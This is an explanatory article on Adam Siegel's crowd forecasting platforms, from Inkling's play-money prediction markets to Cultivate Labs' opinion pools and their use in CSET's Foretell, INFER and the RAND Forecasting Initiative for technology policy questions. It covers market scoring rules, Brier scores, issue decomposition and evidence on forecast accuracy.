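# Adam Siegel on crowd forecasting of AI and emerging technology

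## Inkling Markets: from prediction markets to pooled forecasts

Adam Siegel is a software entrepreneur who has built crowd forecasting platforms since 2006. Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates of a future event from many people and combining them into one. At Siegel's first company, Inkling Markets, people traded shares in the event. His second, Cultivate Labs, now mostly asks them for a probability directly. Research institutes and governments have used Cultivate's software to forecast AI and other emerging technologies.

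When Siegel started, academics were enthusiastic about prediction markets. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* recounts that in 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that these markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Siegel had come to prediction markets through a complaint about how large companies work.

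### From Accenture to Inkling

Siegel spent a decade as a technology consultant at Accenture, according to *Adam Siegel*, a short Belfer Center biography. Washingtonian magazine, which profiled him in January 2015, traced Inkling to those jobs, where he often found that executives made decisions without hearing enough from their employees. He told the magazine that in both companies and government, "it is just not welcome to report bad information".

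Siegel's 2009 article *Inkling*, in the Journal of Prediction Markets, describes an IT project manager at an energy company who was rolling out Windows Vista to 10,000 people, late and over budget. Three vice-presidents shared responsibility for the project, but their lieutenants hid from them how badly it was going. Going over the lieutenants' heads was "political suicide". A market on the completion date would have let the people who knew the truth record it without any one of them having to tell the vice-presidents.

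Siegel founded Inkling in 2006 with Nathan Kontny, another former Accenture consultant. *Inkling*, the company's entry in the start-up investor Y Combinator's directory, lists it in the winter 2006 batch, with Siegel as chief executive and Kontny as chief technology officer. By June of that year they were running a pilot with the publisher O'Reilly Media, according to Inkling Markets' *Wall Street Journal Mention* (2006), which also mentioned other projects the company could not yet disclose. Chevron, Ford, Lockheed Martin, the US Defense Department and several intelligence agencies later became clients. The company also ran a free public site, which had 50,000 registered users and 750 to 1,000 trades a day, according to Washingtonian.

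Cultivate Labs was founded in 2014 according to the Belfer Center, but in 2015 according to a HackerNoon survey of companies in the field, which names Ben Roesch as the technical co-founder. Cultivate then acquired Inkling, whose website now directs new customers to Cultivate.

James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* gave Siegel the idea, and most others in the business presented accuracy as the main benefit of a prediction market. Siegel thought it might be just as valuable for managers to learn what their employees expected, even if the employees turned out to be "absolutely wrong". This early view matters for judging everything he built afterwards, because it implies that a platform can be useful even with mediocre forecasts, provided they reveal a problem early. It also implies that a platform can fail despite excellent forecasts if nobody with authority looks at them.

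### How a play-money market works

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays 1 point when a project finishes on time and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.30 can be read as a 30% probability. Inkling's traders used play money, points with no cash value. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which markets worked well without real money. Servan-Schreiber (2026) defends the same position in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, but has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years.

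In an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. That is a problem inside a company, where perhaps thirty people care about a given question and few of them are online at once. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. Siegel wrote that all of Inkling's markets used Hanson's market scoring rule, which is a family of formulas. Atanasov and colleagues, who ran markets on Inkling's software in the early 2010s, specify the logarithmic version.

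The logarithmic rule starts from a cost function, which Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* sets out in its general form. For a yes-or-no question it is

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of a Yes share at any moment is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum of the two exponentials, so the Yes and No prices always add up to 1.

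In a new market where b = 100 and nobody holds any shares, C is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, and the price of Yes is 50%. If a trader buys 50 Yes shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4. The trader pays the difference, 28.1 points, and the price moves to about 62%. If the event happens, the shares pay 50 points, a profit of 21.9; otherwise the trader loses the 28.1.

A trader who thinks the true probability is 62% should buy shares until the price reaches 62%, since any further share would cost more than they think it is worth. Someone who thinks it is 55% can then expect to profit from selling about 30 shares, which brings the price down to 55%. Each trader has a reason to move the price to their own estimate, as far as their points and willingness to take risks allow.

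The constant b sets how hard the price is to move. Buying 100 shares in a new market raises the price from 50% to 73% when b is 100, but only to about 60% when b is 250, the value Atanasov and colleagues adopted based on Inkling's experience. The constant also limits the market maker's loss to b × ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. With play money, nobody has to fund that loss, which is part of why the design suits a company.

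### What Inkling's clients ran into

By 2009 Inkling had seen more than 1,000 marketplaces and tens of thousands of questions. The largest marketplace was CNN's on the 2008 elections, where more than 55,000 traders made close to 3 million trades in nine months. Corporate clients asked when a milestone would be reached, how much market share a competitor would gain, or whether a research project would make it into a product. One manufacturer with a research budget of several hundred million dollars told Siegel that it needed a credible way to cancel projects that had become "money pits".

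Siegel offered every prospective client a free pilot, and many of the pilots failed. He blamed the failures on frightened senior managers, poorly chosen questions and too few traders. Managers who could introduce a market across departments were often nervous about what it would reveal and ended the pilot before it could prove anything. He conceded that this made insular, political companies, which arguably needed markets most, the hardest places to start one. A global consumer products company he interviewed had spent "a good year" overcoming resistance from management, after which implementation was easy.

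The pilots that survived usually had a sponsor in senior management, or a respected employee at any level who kept thinking up good questions and recruiting others. They included questions with a clear business use early on. People also began to cite the probabilities in status reports and conversation, though this seems to describe success more than explain it. Siegel described his reasons for failure as hypotheses and his reasons for success as things the company had learned. He did not count how many pilots succeeded or failed, so both lists are best read as an experienced vendor's judgment.

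His practical advice is more specific:

- **Participation.** Between 65% and 75% of the people invited to a corporate marketplace usually joined. A small share became fanatical, many made a few trades a month, and the rest traded once or twice and drifted away. Siegel therefore told clients to invite as many people with some insight as they could, and to aim for at least 15 to 20 traders per market. Twenty markets for 100 people would spread the trading too thin, while a single market would draw everyone's money and swing wildly.
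- **Incentives.** He thought cash unnecessary. A prize for the richest trader backfired, because one person soon pulled far ahead and everyone else lost interest. A lottery in which more play money bought a better chance of winning worked better. One large client set its marketing group against its sales team and rewarded the side with the higher average worth each quarter.
- **Communication.** Someone had to keep talking about the market, in a blog or a weekly email, and a senior executive had to tell staff that management would look at the results. Running a marketplace took one or two people 8 to 12 hours a week for the first three months, then 2 to 4 hours.
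- **Questions.** The commonest mistake was a question that no later fact could settle, such as whether the company should invest in a given technology. Short questions kept people coming back, since traders won or lost quickly.

The benefits to the clients are less clear. Cisco's representative told Siegel that a group view of an outcome gave the business "a sense of what is likely", but offered no figures. The consumer products company was still assessing the quantitative value, but had noticed commercial staff reading up on technology, and technical staff on commerce, to trade well. Neither client named a decision that a market had changed.

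Siegel did have data on accuracy. Using a method Google had used, he took more than 7,000 Inkling markets and checked whether answers with a final price of $10 (out of $100) came true about 10% of the time, and so on up the scale. Prices matched frequencies closely, with the largest gap for prices between $40 and $50. This is decent evidence that the prices were calibrated, meaning they could be read as probabilities. But Siegel used prices from the end of each market's life, when much of the uncertainty may have gone. The price three months earlier matters more for the "early warning system" he was selling.

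### From trading to asking

Trading put people off. Inkling Markets (2007) reported on its blog that users often set up yes-or-no questions with separate stocks for Yes and No. Traders then had to decide whether to bet against No, which amounts to betting on Yes, and many found this confusing. Two years later, Cisco said "the biggest issue" in getting employees to take part was educating them, starting with how the markets worked.

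The scoreboard was also discouraging. In Inkling Markets' *I, Benthinkin* (2015), a developer who had joined the company the previous September and already had experience on two other prediction markets described starting on the public site with 5,000 "Inkles" when the leaders held hundreds of millions. Reaching the top ten would take more than thirteen doublings, which might reasonably have put off someone less enthusiastic.

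Cultivate's first remedy was to hide the market. On its AlphaCast site, users appeared only to enter how likely they thought an event was, but a full market was running behind that screen, as Siegel pointed out to HackerNoon's author. The logarithmic rule makes it easy for software to convert a probability into a trade. If the price is 50% and b = 100, a user who types 62% is in effect ordering about 50 shares.

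The company later dropped markets altogether. The futurist Ross Dawson reports in *Prediction markets and crowdsourced futures*, a guide he updated in July 2026, that Cultivate made the change after fifteen years. Those years must be counted from Inkling's start in 2006, which would put the change around 2021. In Dawson's paraphrase, the company argued that the choice of mechanism matters less than asking good questions and engaging people. It also thought that a market could scare off some of the people it was meant to attract and that it left room for manipulation.

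Inkling's history supports the point about intimidation better than the one about manipulation. Siegel described one serious case of manipulation, in a public market on Chicago's 2007 aldermanic elections, where supporters opened multiple accounts to push up their candidates' prices. He had never heard of collusion in private corporate markets, and he argued that a large and varied crowd would trade against anyone who distorted a price. Asking for probabilities instead may not reduce manipulation, because fake accounts can shift an average too, and nobody earns anything by correcting the distortion.

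### Opinion pools and how to score them

The opinion pool, or prediction poll, replaced trading. People state probabilities directly, and a formula combines them. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*, from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that became a partner of Cultivate's, illustrates the method with the question of whether organisers would cancel the 2022 Olympics. If three people say 80%, 65% and 90%, the consensus is the average, about 78%. If the second person then reads reassuring news and drops to 50%, the consensus falls to about 73%. Participants usually also write a short rationale, so readers can see why the forecast changed. According to ARLIS, most organisations now work this way, and markets remain mainly where real money is involved.

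Most serious pools do more than average the forecasts. They may drop stale ones, give extra weight to people with good records, and push the result away from 50%, which is called extremizing. Pools extremize because each person holds only part of the evidence, so an average of their views tends to be too close to 50%. Atanasov and colleagues used the formula p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a set to 1.5 for their ordinary forecasters. In the Olympic example, this turns 78% into 87%.

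The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the common version, which runs from 0 to 1. The Olympics went ahead, so the outcome counts as 0 and the 78% consensus scores 0.783², or 0.61, which is poor. The three individuals score 0.64, 0.42 and 0.81, an average of 0.62. With squared errors, the mean forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, and here it scores slightly better.

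Raw scores are unfair to people who pick hard questions. A relative Brier score corrects for this by subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's on the same questions, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the crowd. With the consensus as the crowd's forecast, the person who said 65% gets 0.42 − 0.61 = −0.19, and the person who said 90% gets +0.20.

A correct forecast is worth more six months ahead than on the last day. In *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) criticised how Cultivate's own Accuracy Score handles timing. They proposed a replacement that also considers when a forecaster made the bad forecasts.

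### Did the switch cost accuracy?

Atanasov and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, partly on Inkling's software. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research arm. Two of Atanasov's co-authors, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, had helped create the project.

In the tournament's fourth season, the project gave four groups the same 136 questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Two groups traded in logarithmic markets. The other two gave probabilities in teams whose members could share information, and an algorithm then weighted and extremized the forecasts. For each method, one group consisted of elite forecasters who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, and the other was an ordinary crowd more than three times as large. The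 scores below are average daily Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a constant 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Method | Elite crowd | Ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team-based poll | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

The polls did slightly better in both columns, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The elite's advantage of about 21% was well beyond what chance could produce. Even a simple average of forecasts from two elite teams, together 24 to 28 people, beat the whole ordinary crowd of 430.

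So Cultivate probably gave up no accuracy by dropping markets, as long as it pooled forecasts well. A plain average of the ordinary crowd's forecasts scored 0.228, a little worse than the ordinary market's 0.215, though the gap is too small to draw a firm conclusion from. A market automatically gives more weight to confident and successful traders, because they move the price more, but someone has to build that weighting into a pool.

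The authors acknowledge a weakness in the elite comparison. Ordinary forecasters were mostly assigned a method at random, but returning elite forecasters chose theirs, and 85 of 107 chose polls. Any bias probably favours polls and seems unlikely to overturn a tie. Extremizing the elite market's prices, with a setting that fitted the previous season, improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161, so part of the remaining gap also looks easy to close.

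Inkling's original design holds up well in the same data. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either a logarithmic market or a conventional exchange, where traders dealt with one another. The logarithmic market did better over 147 questions, scoring 0.211 against the exchange's 0.245, and its advantage was larger on questions with few traders. Trading is usually thin in corporate markets, so Siegel had picked the right kind of market for companies that wanted to run one.

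Polls have a practical advantage for an organisation that wants to find its good forecasters. Among ordinary participants, rankings in one season correlated with rankings in the next at 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where one large lucky bet can give a trader a high ranking for the season. Atanasov and colleagues therefore recommend polls to managers who are starting fresh and want to identify talent, but see little reason for managers who are satisfied with a logarithmic market to switch.

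None of this tests Cultivate's stated reason for switching, which was engagement. The project's forecasters were volunteers with university degrees who completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training, and active ones received a $250 gift certificate. Busy employees are in a different situation. It remains plausible that they will enter a percentage but won't learn to trade, though the evidence for that is Inkling's experience with its clients rather than an experiment.

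The result about elites is harder to reconcile with Siegel's early advice to invite as many people as possible. It also shows a limit of his 7,000-market check, because elite and ordinary crowds were about equally well calibrated and differed only in discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. If the aim is to hear what employees think, a broad crowd is still the right choice, and a select panel of 25 would defeat the purpose. For a client who wants the most accurate forecast, Siegel had already suggested something close to the answer in 2009, though he meant it as an incentive. He proposed inviting the best 1,000 of 10,000 traders into a separate market every three months and removing those who stopped performing.

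## Foretell: connecting forecasts to policy questions about technology

Siegel told companies to ask only questions whose answers could later be verified. This advice is harder for a government to follow because policymakers want to know things like how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades, and people will never agree on exactly what counts as an interest or a threat. Forecasters can put a probability on a more specific event, such as a skirmish in the South China Sea killing at least two Americans by the end of the year.

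In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, the prediction expert J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project say that a forecasting question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, the IARPA tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more relevant to policy.

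### Forecasting the early signs

Scenario planning has the opposite weakness, because planners describe several possible futures in detail but don't say how likely each one is. A 2020 RAND report on Chinese strategy, for instance, ended with four versions of China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. No government can prepare for all four. Vivid detail can also mislead people into judging a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China for any reason.

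Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, chosen so that the answers give early signs of whether it is arriving. For a triumphant China, they suggested asking:

- whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020
- whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023
- when China's global television network would overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa

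If the probability for Itu Aba rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once, but the change shouldn't decide the debate about China's future. The United States might need to rethink its strategy if forecasts across the whole cluster moved the same way.

Intelligence agencies have watched for warning signs such as large troop movements since at least the 1960s. The authors argue that clusters improve on this because a precise question leaves no room to reinterpret events, and a varied set stops one dramatic sign from dominating. A forecast can also change before the event happens. Their argument depends on near-term signs being informative about the distant future, since they concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead. They give examples of such signs but don't test them.

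### What Foretell asked

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, was already trying something similar. *Introducing Foretell* (2020) announced CSET's public forecasting platform in June, four months before the Foreign Affairs article. CSET's researchers credited an earlier version of Tetlock's idea. Cultivate Labs built and maintained the site. By October, about 1,000 people had registered, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

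Forecasters on Foretell predicted what percentage of O visas, which go mainly to people with extraordinary ability and their families and assistants, would go to Chinese nationals in fiscal 2022. For another question, they predicted how many of five named Chinese chipmakers would face new US export controls in 2021. CSET left out two other chipmakers that the US government had already restricted, and specified which official notices or press reports would count. At one point, the crowd gave a 34% chance to none, 37% to one and 29% to two or more. A recurring question was how many US job postings would require machine learning skills. For the third quarter of 2020, the crowd's median forecast was 37,271, and the actual number was 39,364.

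Few policymakers would care about the number of job postings in itself, so CSET linked such questions to scenarios set three to seven years ahead. Each scenario had "predictors", which were trends described in plain language, such as rising US-China tensions. Each predictor had several "metrics" that people could forecast over 3 to 18 months. Cultivate later called predictors "drivers" and metrics "signals".

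### Turning forecasts into an index

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, showed how forecasts were meant to connect to policy questions, using three scenarios for 2025. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, US-China tensions rise while the AI industry booms. In Virtually Integrated, tensions ease, the industry booms and much technical work goes remote. In Domestic & Securitized, tensions rise, and the industry declines and relies more on defence funding. After consulting experts, they dropped a fourth scenario, in which tensions ease and the industry declines, as unlikely.

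For each signal, they compared the crowd's forecast with an extrapolation of the historical data. They divided the gap by the width of the extrapolation's 95% confidence interval, the range in which past data suggested the figure should fall. The result, which they called trend departure, puts forecasts about dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the extrapolation. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 142/156, or 0.9.

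Four signals represented rising tensions: falling trade (0.9), fewer O visas for Chinese nationals (1.1), more unfavourable American views of China (0.5) and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). Their simple average is 0.6, but an analyst who gave trade half the weight and incursions a tenth would get 0.8.

This table gives their figures for all five drivers, and the direction in which each scenario expects the driver to move.

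| Driver | Crowd's departure from trend | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | up | down | up |
| Defense Department AI research | +0.2 | up | down | up |
| Commercial AI research | +0.2 | up | up | down |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | not used | up | down |
| Remote technical work | +5.2 | not used | up | flat or down |

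Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They declined to calculate a score for each scenario because, with so few signals, the choice and weighting of drivers would magnify any errors. They were right to be careful, because a single signal can change the ranking. A plain average of the numbers in the table, with the sign reversed wherever a scenario expects a fall, gives Virtually Integrated 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Virtually Integrated, which Page and colleagues thought the world was moving away from, ranks first only because of the 5.2 for remote software jobs. CSET later reported a forecast departure of 1.7 for a similar question, perhaps covering a different period. Using 1.7 instead puts Tense Economic-Security Balance first.

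### Did the crowd see changes coming?

An index of departures from trend is useful only if the crowd can foresee them. In March 2021 CSET checked the 16 questions of this kind whose answers were known. For US-China trade in 2020, the extrapolation was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd was right that trade would fall below the trend but overestimated the shortfall. On the standardised scale, the crowd's error was 0.3 and the extrapolation's was 0.5.

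Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the extrapolation's was 0.54. The crowd did better on nine questions, worse on two and about the same on five. CSET counted a departure of at least 0.3 as moderate. By that standard, the crowd predicted eight departures, and all eight happened in the direction it expected. Having no false alarms is a good record for what CSET hoped would become a warning system. The crowd missed four other departures, including declines in funding for facial recognition companies and in negative coverage of the technology.

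The record is also small, as CSET stressed. Some questions stayed open into the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen early data, though CSET checked the riskiest cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference. About a third of the crowd's total advantage came from the question on remote software jobs. Extrapolating from earlier years was bound to fail on that question in 2020, and anyone following the pandemic could have done better. A comparison with subject experts would have been a harder test. CSET planned one, and its next large study did include both experts and the crowd, though for a different purpose.

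### Issue decomposition, from interviews to forecasts

Foretell's approach fed into Cultivate's procedure for breaking up a broad policy question, which the company calls issue decomposition. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which later took over the platform, explains the procedure in *Issue Decomposition* (2022). RAND credits Cultivate with developing it from analytic techniques used in US intelligence, and cites a blog post by Siegel on its origins. RAND's explanation doesn't separate Siegel's contribution from his staff's or CSET's. Page and colleagues thanked Siegel for his input to *Future Indices* but took sole responsibility for its views.

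The procedure starts with a strategic question that is too broad to forecast. Analysts list the drivers that directly influence the answer and divide any that are too broad into sub-drivers. For each driver or sub-driver, they look for signals, meaning events or measurements that would show which way it is moving. They turn the signals into forecast questions with dates and rules for settling them. Recomposition then combines the forecasts into a statement about the strategic question, which may be a dashboard, a written summary or an index.

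The fullest example is Page's *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (2021). Its strategic question was how the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley would change over five years. Google employees had protested against their company's defence work in 2018, and experts disagreed about how deep the rift was. Page wanted to identify the specific expectations behind their disagreement, then have the crowd judge those expectations as a neutral third party.

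Page recruited people from government, industry and academia who knew the subject and were likely to disagree. They included current or former staff of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and the Defense Department. Two worked at CSET, including Catherine Aiken, who also co-wrote the interim report. In interviews, Page asked them to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons.

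Page drew six drivers from those reasons: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technical capabilities, the strength of the US tech sector, political polarization, distrust of the military and government, and protests in Silicon Valley. He also chose two measures of the relationship, contracts and the department's access to technical talent. He then found 19 signals, without using sub-drivers. One signal for Chinese military aggression was the chance of China firing on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months.

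The interim report, *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021), had listed seven drivers and 20 signals. The seventh driver, general geopolitical threats, depended on a single outside index. When the index's compilers changed their method, Page dropped the signal and, with it, the driver.

Seventeen experts then completed a survey, in which they said how each driver would affect the relationship and gave their own forecasts for the signals. Ten expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Foretell began asking its crowd about the same signals in August 2021, and by 4 November it had more than 2,700 forecasts from 382 people. These are the three signals on which the two groups of experts differed by a statistically significant margin, and one on which the crowd disagreed with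 both groups.

| Signal | Experts expecting improvement | Other experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big tech companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual Defense Department contracts with those companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Employee protest against a big tech company's defence work within a year | 38% | 56% | 25% |

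On the first three, the crowd sided with the experts who did not expect improvement, but on protests it was more hopeful than either group. Page's method narrowed a vague argument to a few points that data could eventually settle. But with 19 signals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so the three deserve some caution.

Even a perfect revenue forecast would not settle how a stronger tech sector would affect the relationship, because that is a question about cause and effect. Of the 17 experts, 24% thought a stronger sector would improve the relationship and 29% thought it would make the relationship worse. All of those who expected an improvement were among the ten optimists.

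The comparison also wasn't quite fair to the experts, who answered once while the crowd could keep updating. New data on tech funding came out after the experts had replied and probably raised the crowd's forecasts on two other signals. On the other hand, Page used a plain average of all the crowd's forecasts, although Foretell had already identified its 50 most accurate forecasters. Those 50 may have been a better arbiter, since elite groups did much better than ordinary ones in the Good Judgment data.

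Page suggested that experts whose forecasts were outliers should reconsider them, and then reconsider their view of the relationship. His example was anyone who thought China more likely than not to fire on another country's vessel within six months. The experts' forecasts on that question ranged from 1% to 71%, and the crowd's forecast was 15%. Page did not later ask the experts whether the crowd's forecasts had changed their minds, which would have been the most direct test of whether the method helps.

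### Who chooses the signals, and can anyone score the result?

In Page's study, the experts proposed the drivers, and CSET selected the signals with the interviews in mind. This is better than an analyst choosing both alone, because the forecasts then bear on something the experts argue about. The method still favours what people can measure. Several experts thought AI regulation, the Defense Department's culture and the obstacles facing new contractors were critical, but these were hard to measure and none became a driver. For this reason, Page recommended combining the forecasts with qualitative work.

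A signal may also reflect something other than its driver. *Future Indices* used falling trade and visas as signs of US-China tension, but the pandemic was also reducing trade and presumably visas. Averaging such signals can count one shock twice and attribute it to the wrong driver.

People are also poor at recognising which events will matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. They use it to argue for varied clusters of questions, but the people who choose those questions may make the same mistake. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) raised this objection using the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose original paper journalists ignored in 2012.

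An analyst can score a recomposed index only in part. Once the real figures are known, the analyst can recalculate the index from them and compare it with the forecast version. This tests the forecasts but assumes the signals and weights are right. To test the weights, the analyst would need an independent measure of US-China tensions or of the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley, and the index was built because there wasn't one. Page could have asked his experts again after five years whether the relationship had improved, then checked which signals had predicted their answers. That would still be only one case, and learning much about how to weight signals in general would take dozens.

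### What the evidence on decomposition covers

Forecasters often break a question into parts for a different reason, to get a more accurate answer. If an event requires several steps, they estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiply. An online post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, argues that this popular technique has little research behind it. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few experiments that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's. The positive results they did find mostly concerned extrapolating time series, which is quite unlike multiplying probabilities. They also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people.

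*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* points out that errors in the same direction are particularly dangerous. Suppose an event needs five steps, each with a true probability of 90% given the ones before. The event's probability is 0.9^5, or 59%, but a forecaster who estimates 80% for every step gets 33%. More recently, researchers working with AI forecasters got a significant improvement from one decomposition strategy, which somewhat strengthens the case for the technique.

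The purpose of issue decomposition is to choose which questions to ask, so the doubts and the new result have little bearing on it. Foretell's crowd forecast each signal as a whole, and nobody multiplied the answers together. The right test would compare policymakers who receive a decomposition with those who receive an ordinary briefing, to see whether the first group understands the issue better or makes better decisions. CSET did not attempt this in any of its three studies. The warning about shared errors does apply at recomposition, when an analyst combines signals that a single event could move together.

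### A later version from RAND and Metaculus

RAND has since worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a related procedure called integrated strategic forecasting, which they describe as exploratory. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the eventual users first agree on the issue and the timetable. They develop scenarios and break them down into drivers, sub-drivers and signals, much as in Cultivate's method. They then turn the signals into questions, arrange the questions on a map, and feed the forecasts back into the scenarios. When a question resolves surprisingly, they re-examine the assumptions behind the map. They then brief policymakers and repeat the process in step with the policy calendar.

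Issue decomposition can start from a strategic question without any scenarios, as it did in Page's study. The newer procedure makes scenarios central again, which is closer to Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal and to *Future Indices*. It also filters questions by value of information, roughly how much the answer could change someone's view or decision. Foretell's early studies had no such explicit filter.

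A simple example shows how the filter could help. Suppose an analyst considers two scenarios equally likely, and expects a certain export control with 60% probability in one and 30% in the other. If the control is adopted, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first scenario to 67%; if it isn't, that probability falls to 36%. If the control were equally likely in both scenarios, its adoption wouldn't change their probabilities, however important it sounded. The 60% and 30% are still judgments, but writing them down before the forecasts come in commits the analyst to a weight for that signal, which colleagues can challenge. *Future Indices* weighted its signals equally by default.

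## INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative: growth, use and closure

INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) replaced Foretell in January 2022. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, ran it with Cultivate Labs. CSET's researchers had chosen Foretell's questions themselves and then looked for ways to connect the answers to policy, whereas INFER planned to start with policy officials.

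In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022), Adam Russell, ARLIS's chief scientist, told Foretell's users that US policymakers would now define the questions, which would at first cover AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and climate change. He wrote that the forecasts would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions". This was an ambitious promise, since officials would have to both supply the questions and act on the forecasts.

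### Three hosts in six years

Open Philanthropy funded INFER's launch, recommending a grant of $7,993,780 over two years to ARLIS for two forecasting platforms that would help answer policymakers' questions. Russell led the project. One platform was presumably INFER's public site, but Open Philanthropy's short description of the grant doesn't identify either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) later wrote that INFER had hoped to expand from its public site to classified government sites, so the second platform may have been one of those. On a classified site, officials could ask questions that would reveal too much if posted publicly, and analysts could use secret information to answer them. The 2024 account doesn't mention any such site opening.

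In February 2024 the research organisation RAND replaced ARLIS as the partner of Siegel's company, Cultivate. That September RAND relaunched the program as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Cultivate continued to run the platform, as it had under the previous two hosts.

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. By August 2026, the program had closed and its site was a read-only archive. The archive gives neither a closing date nor a reason, and neither has turned up elsewhere. The program resolved a question on 16 April 2026, so it probably closed between then and August.

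### How questions reached officials

In INFER's first year, Siegel told the university's news site, Maryland Today, that the recipients of the forecasts varied but every question was a high priority for someone (*Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*). He compared forecasting with other civic duties, such as voting or commenting on proposed rules, and said people rarely get to help the government "skate to where the puck is going". INFER listed the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the State Department among the organisations it supported.

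The most detailed example is a year-long project for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which wanted to know how the United States could regain its lead in semiconductor innovation. Cultivate used workshops, research and expert reviews to produce a map that broke the problem into parts, then wrote forecast questions to track progress on them. A quarterly report showed the office how likely each scenario looked and how the experts' judgments had changed.

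The only known account of this project is Cultivate's own case study, which a software review site summarises in *Cultivate Ignite Overview*. The summary covers what Cultivate delivered but mentions no decision that the White House made differently. By contrast, another of Cultivate's own case studies on the same page credits forecasts by employees of the oil company Shell with influencing the size of its bids for drilling leases and with a 94% success rate in one lease sale.

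RAND had an advantage over ARLIS here, because it could put forecasts in front of its own researchers, who already wrote for officials. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes several projects from the first year:

- A team studying Russian propaganda asked about its influence on Germany's 2025 elections.
- Researchers studying Africa planned to use forecasts in published commentaries.
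- An unnamed government client collected forecasts on trouble spots from the South China Sea to Syria, to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.
- The initiative hired six of its best forecasters to work alongside RAND analysts as mentors.

These are real connections to people who advise the government. Although the overview has "impact" in its title, it mostly reports what the forecasts would inform later.

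Two RAND employees who did well in an internal forecasting tournament were more cautious in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score from May through September, had not yet used the initiative's forecasts directly in research, though he had used similar methods. Chris Adams thought questions about very unlikely events "often yield little practical value", citing one about Venezuela and Guyana whose probability was so low that the forecasts offered little insight. He would rather ask how many drones Americans will register than whether there will be a drone strike, because registration figures come out monthly and can reveal a trend.

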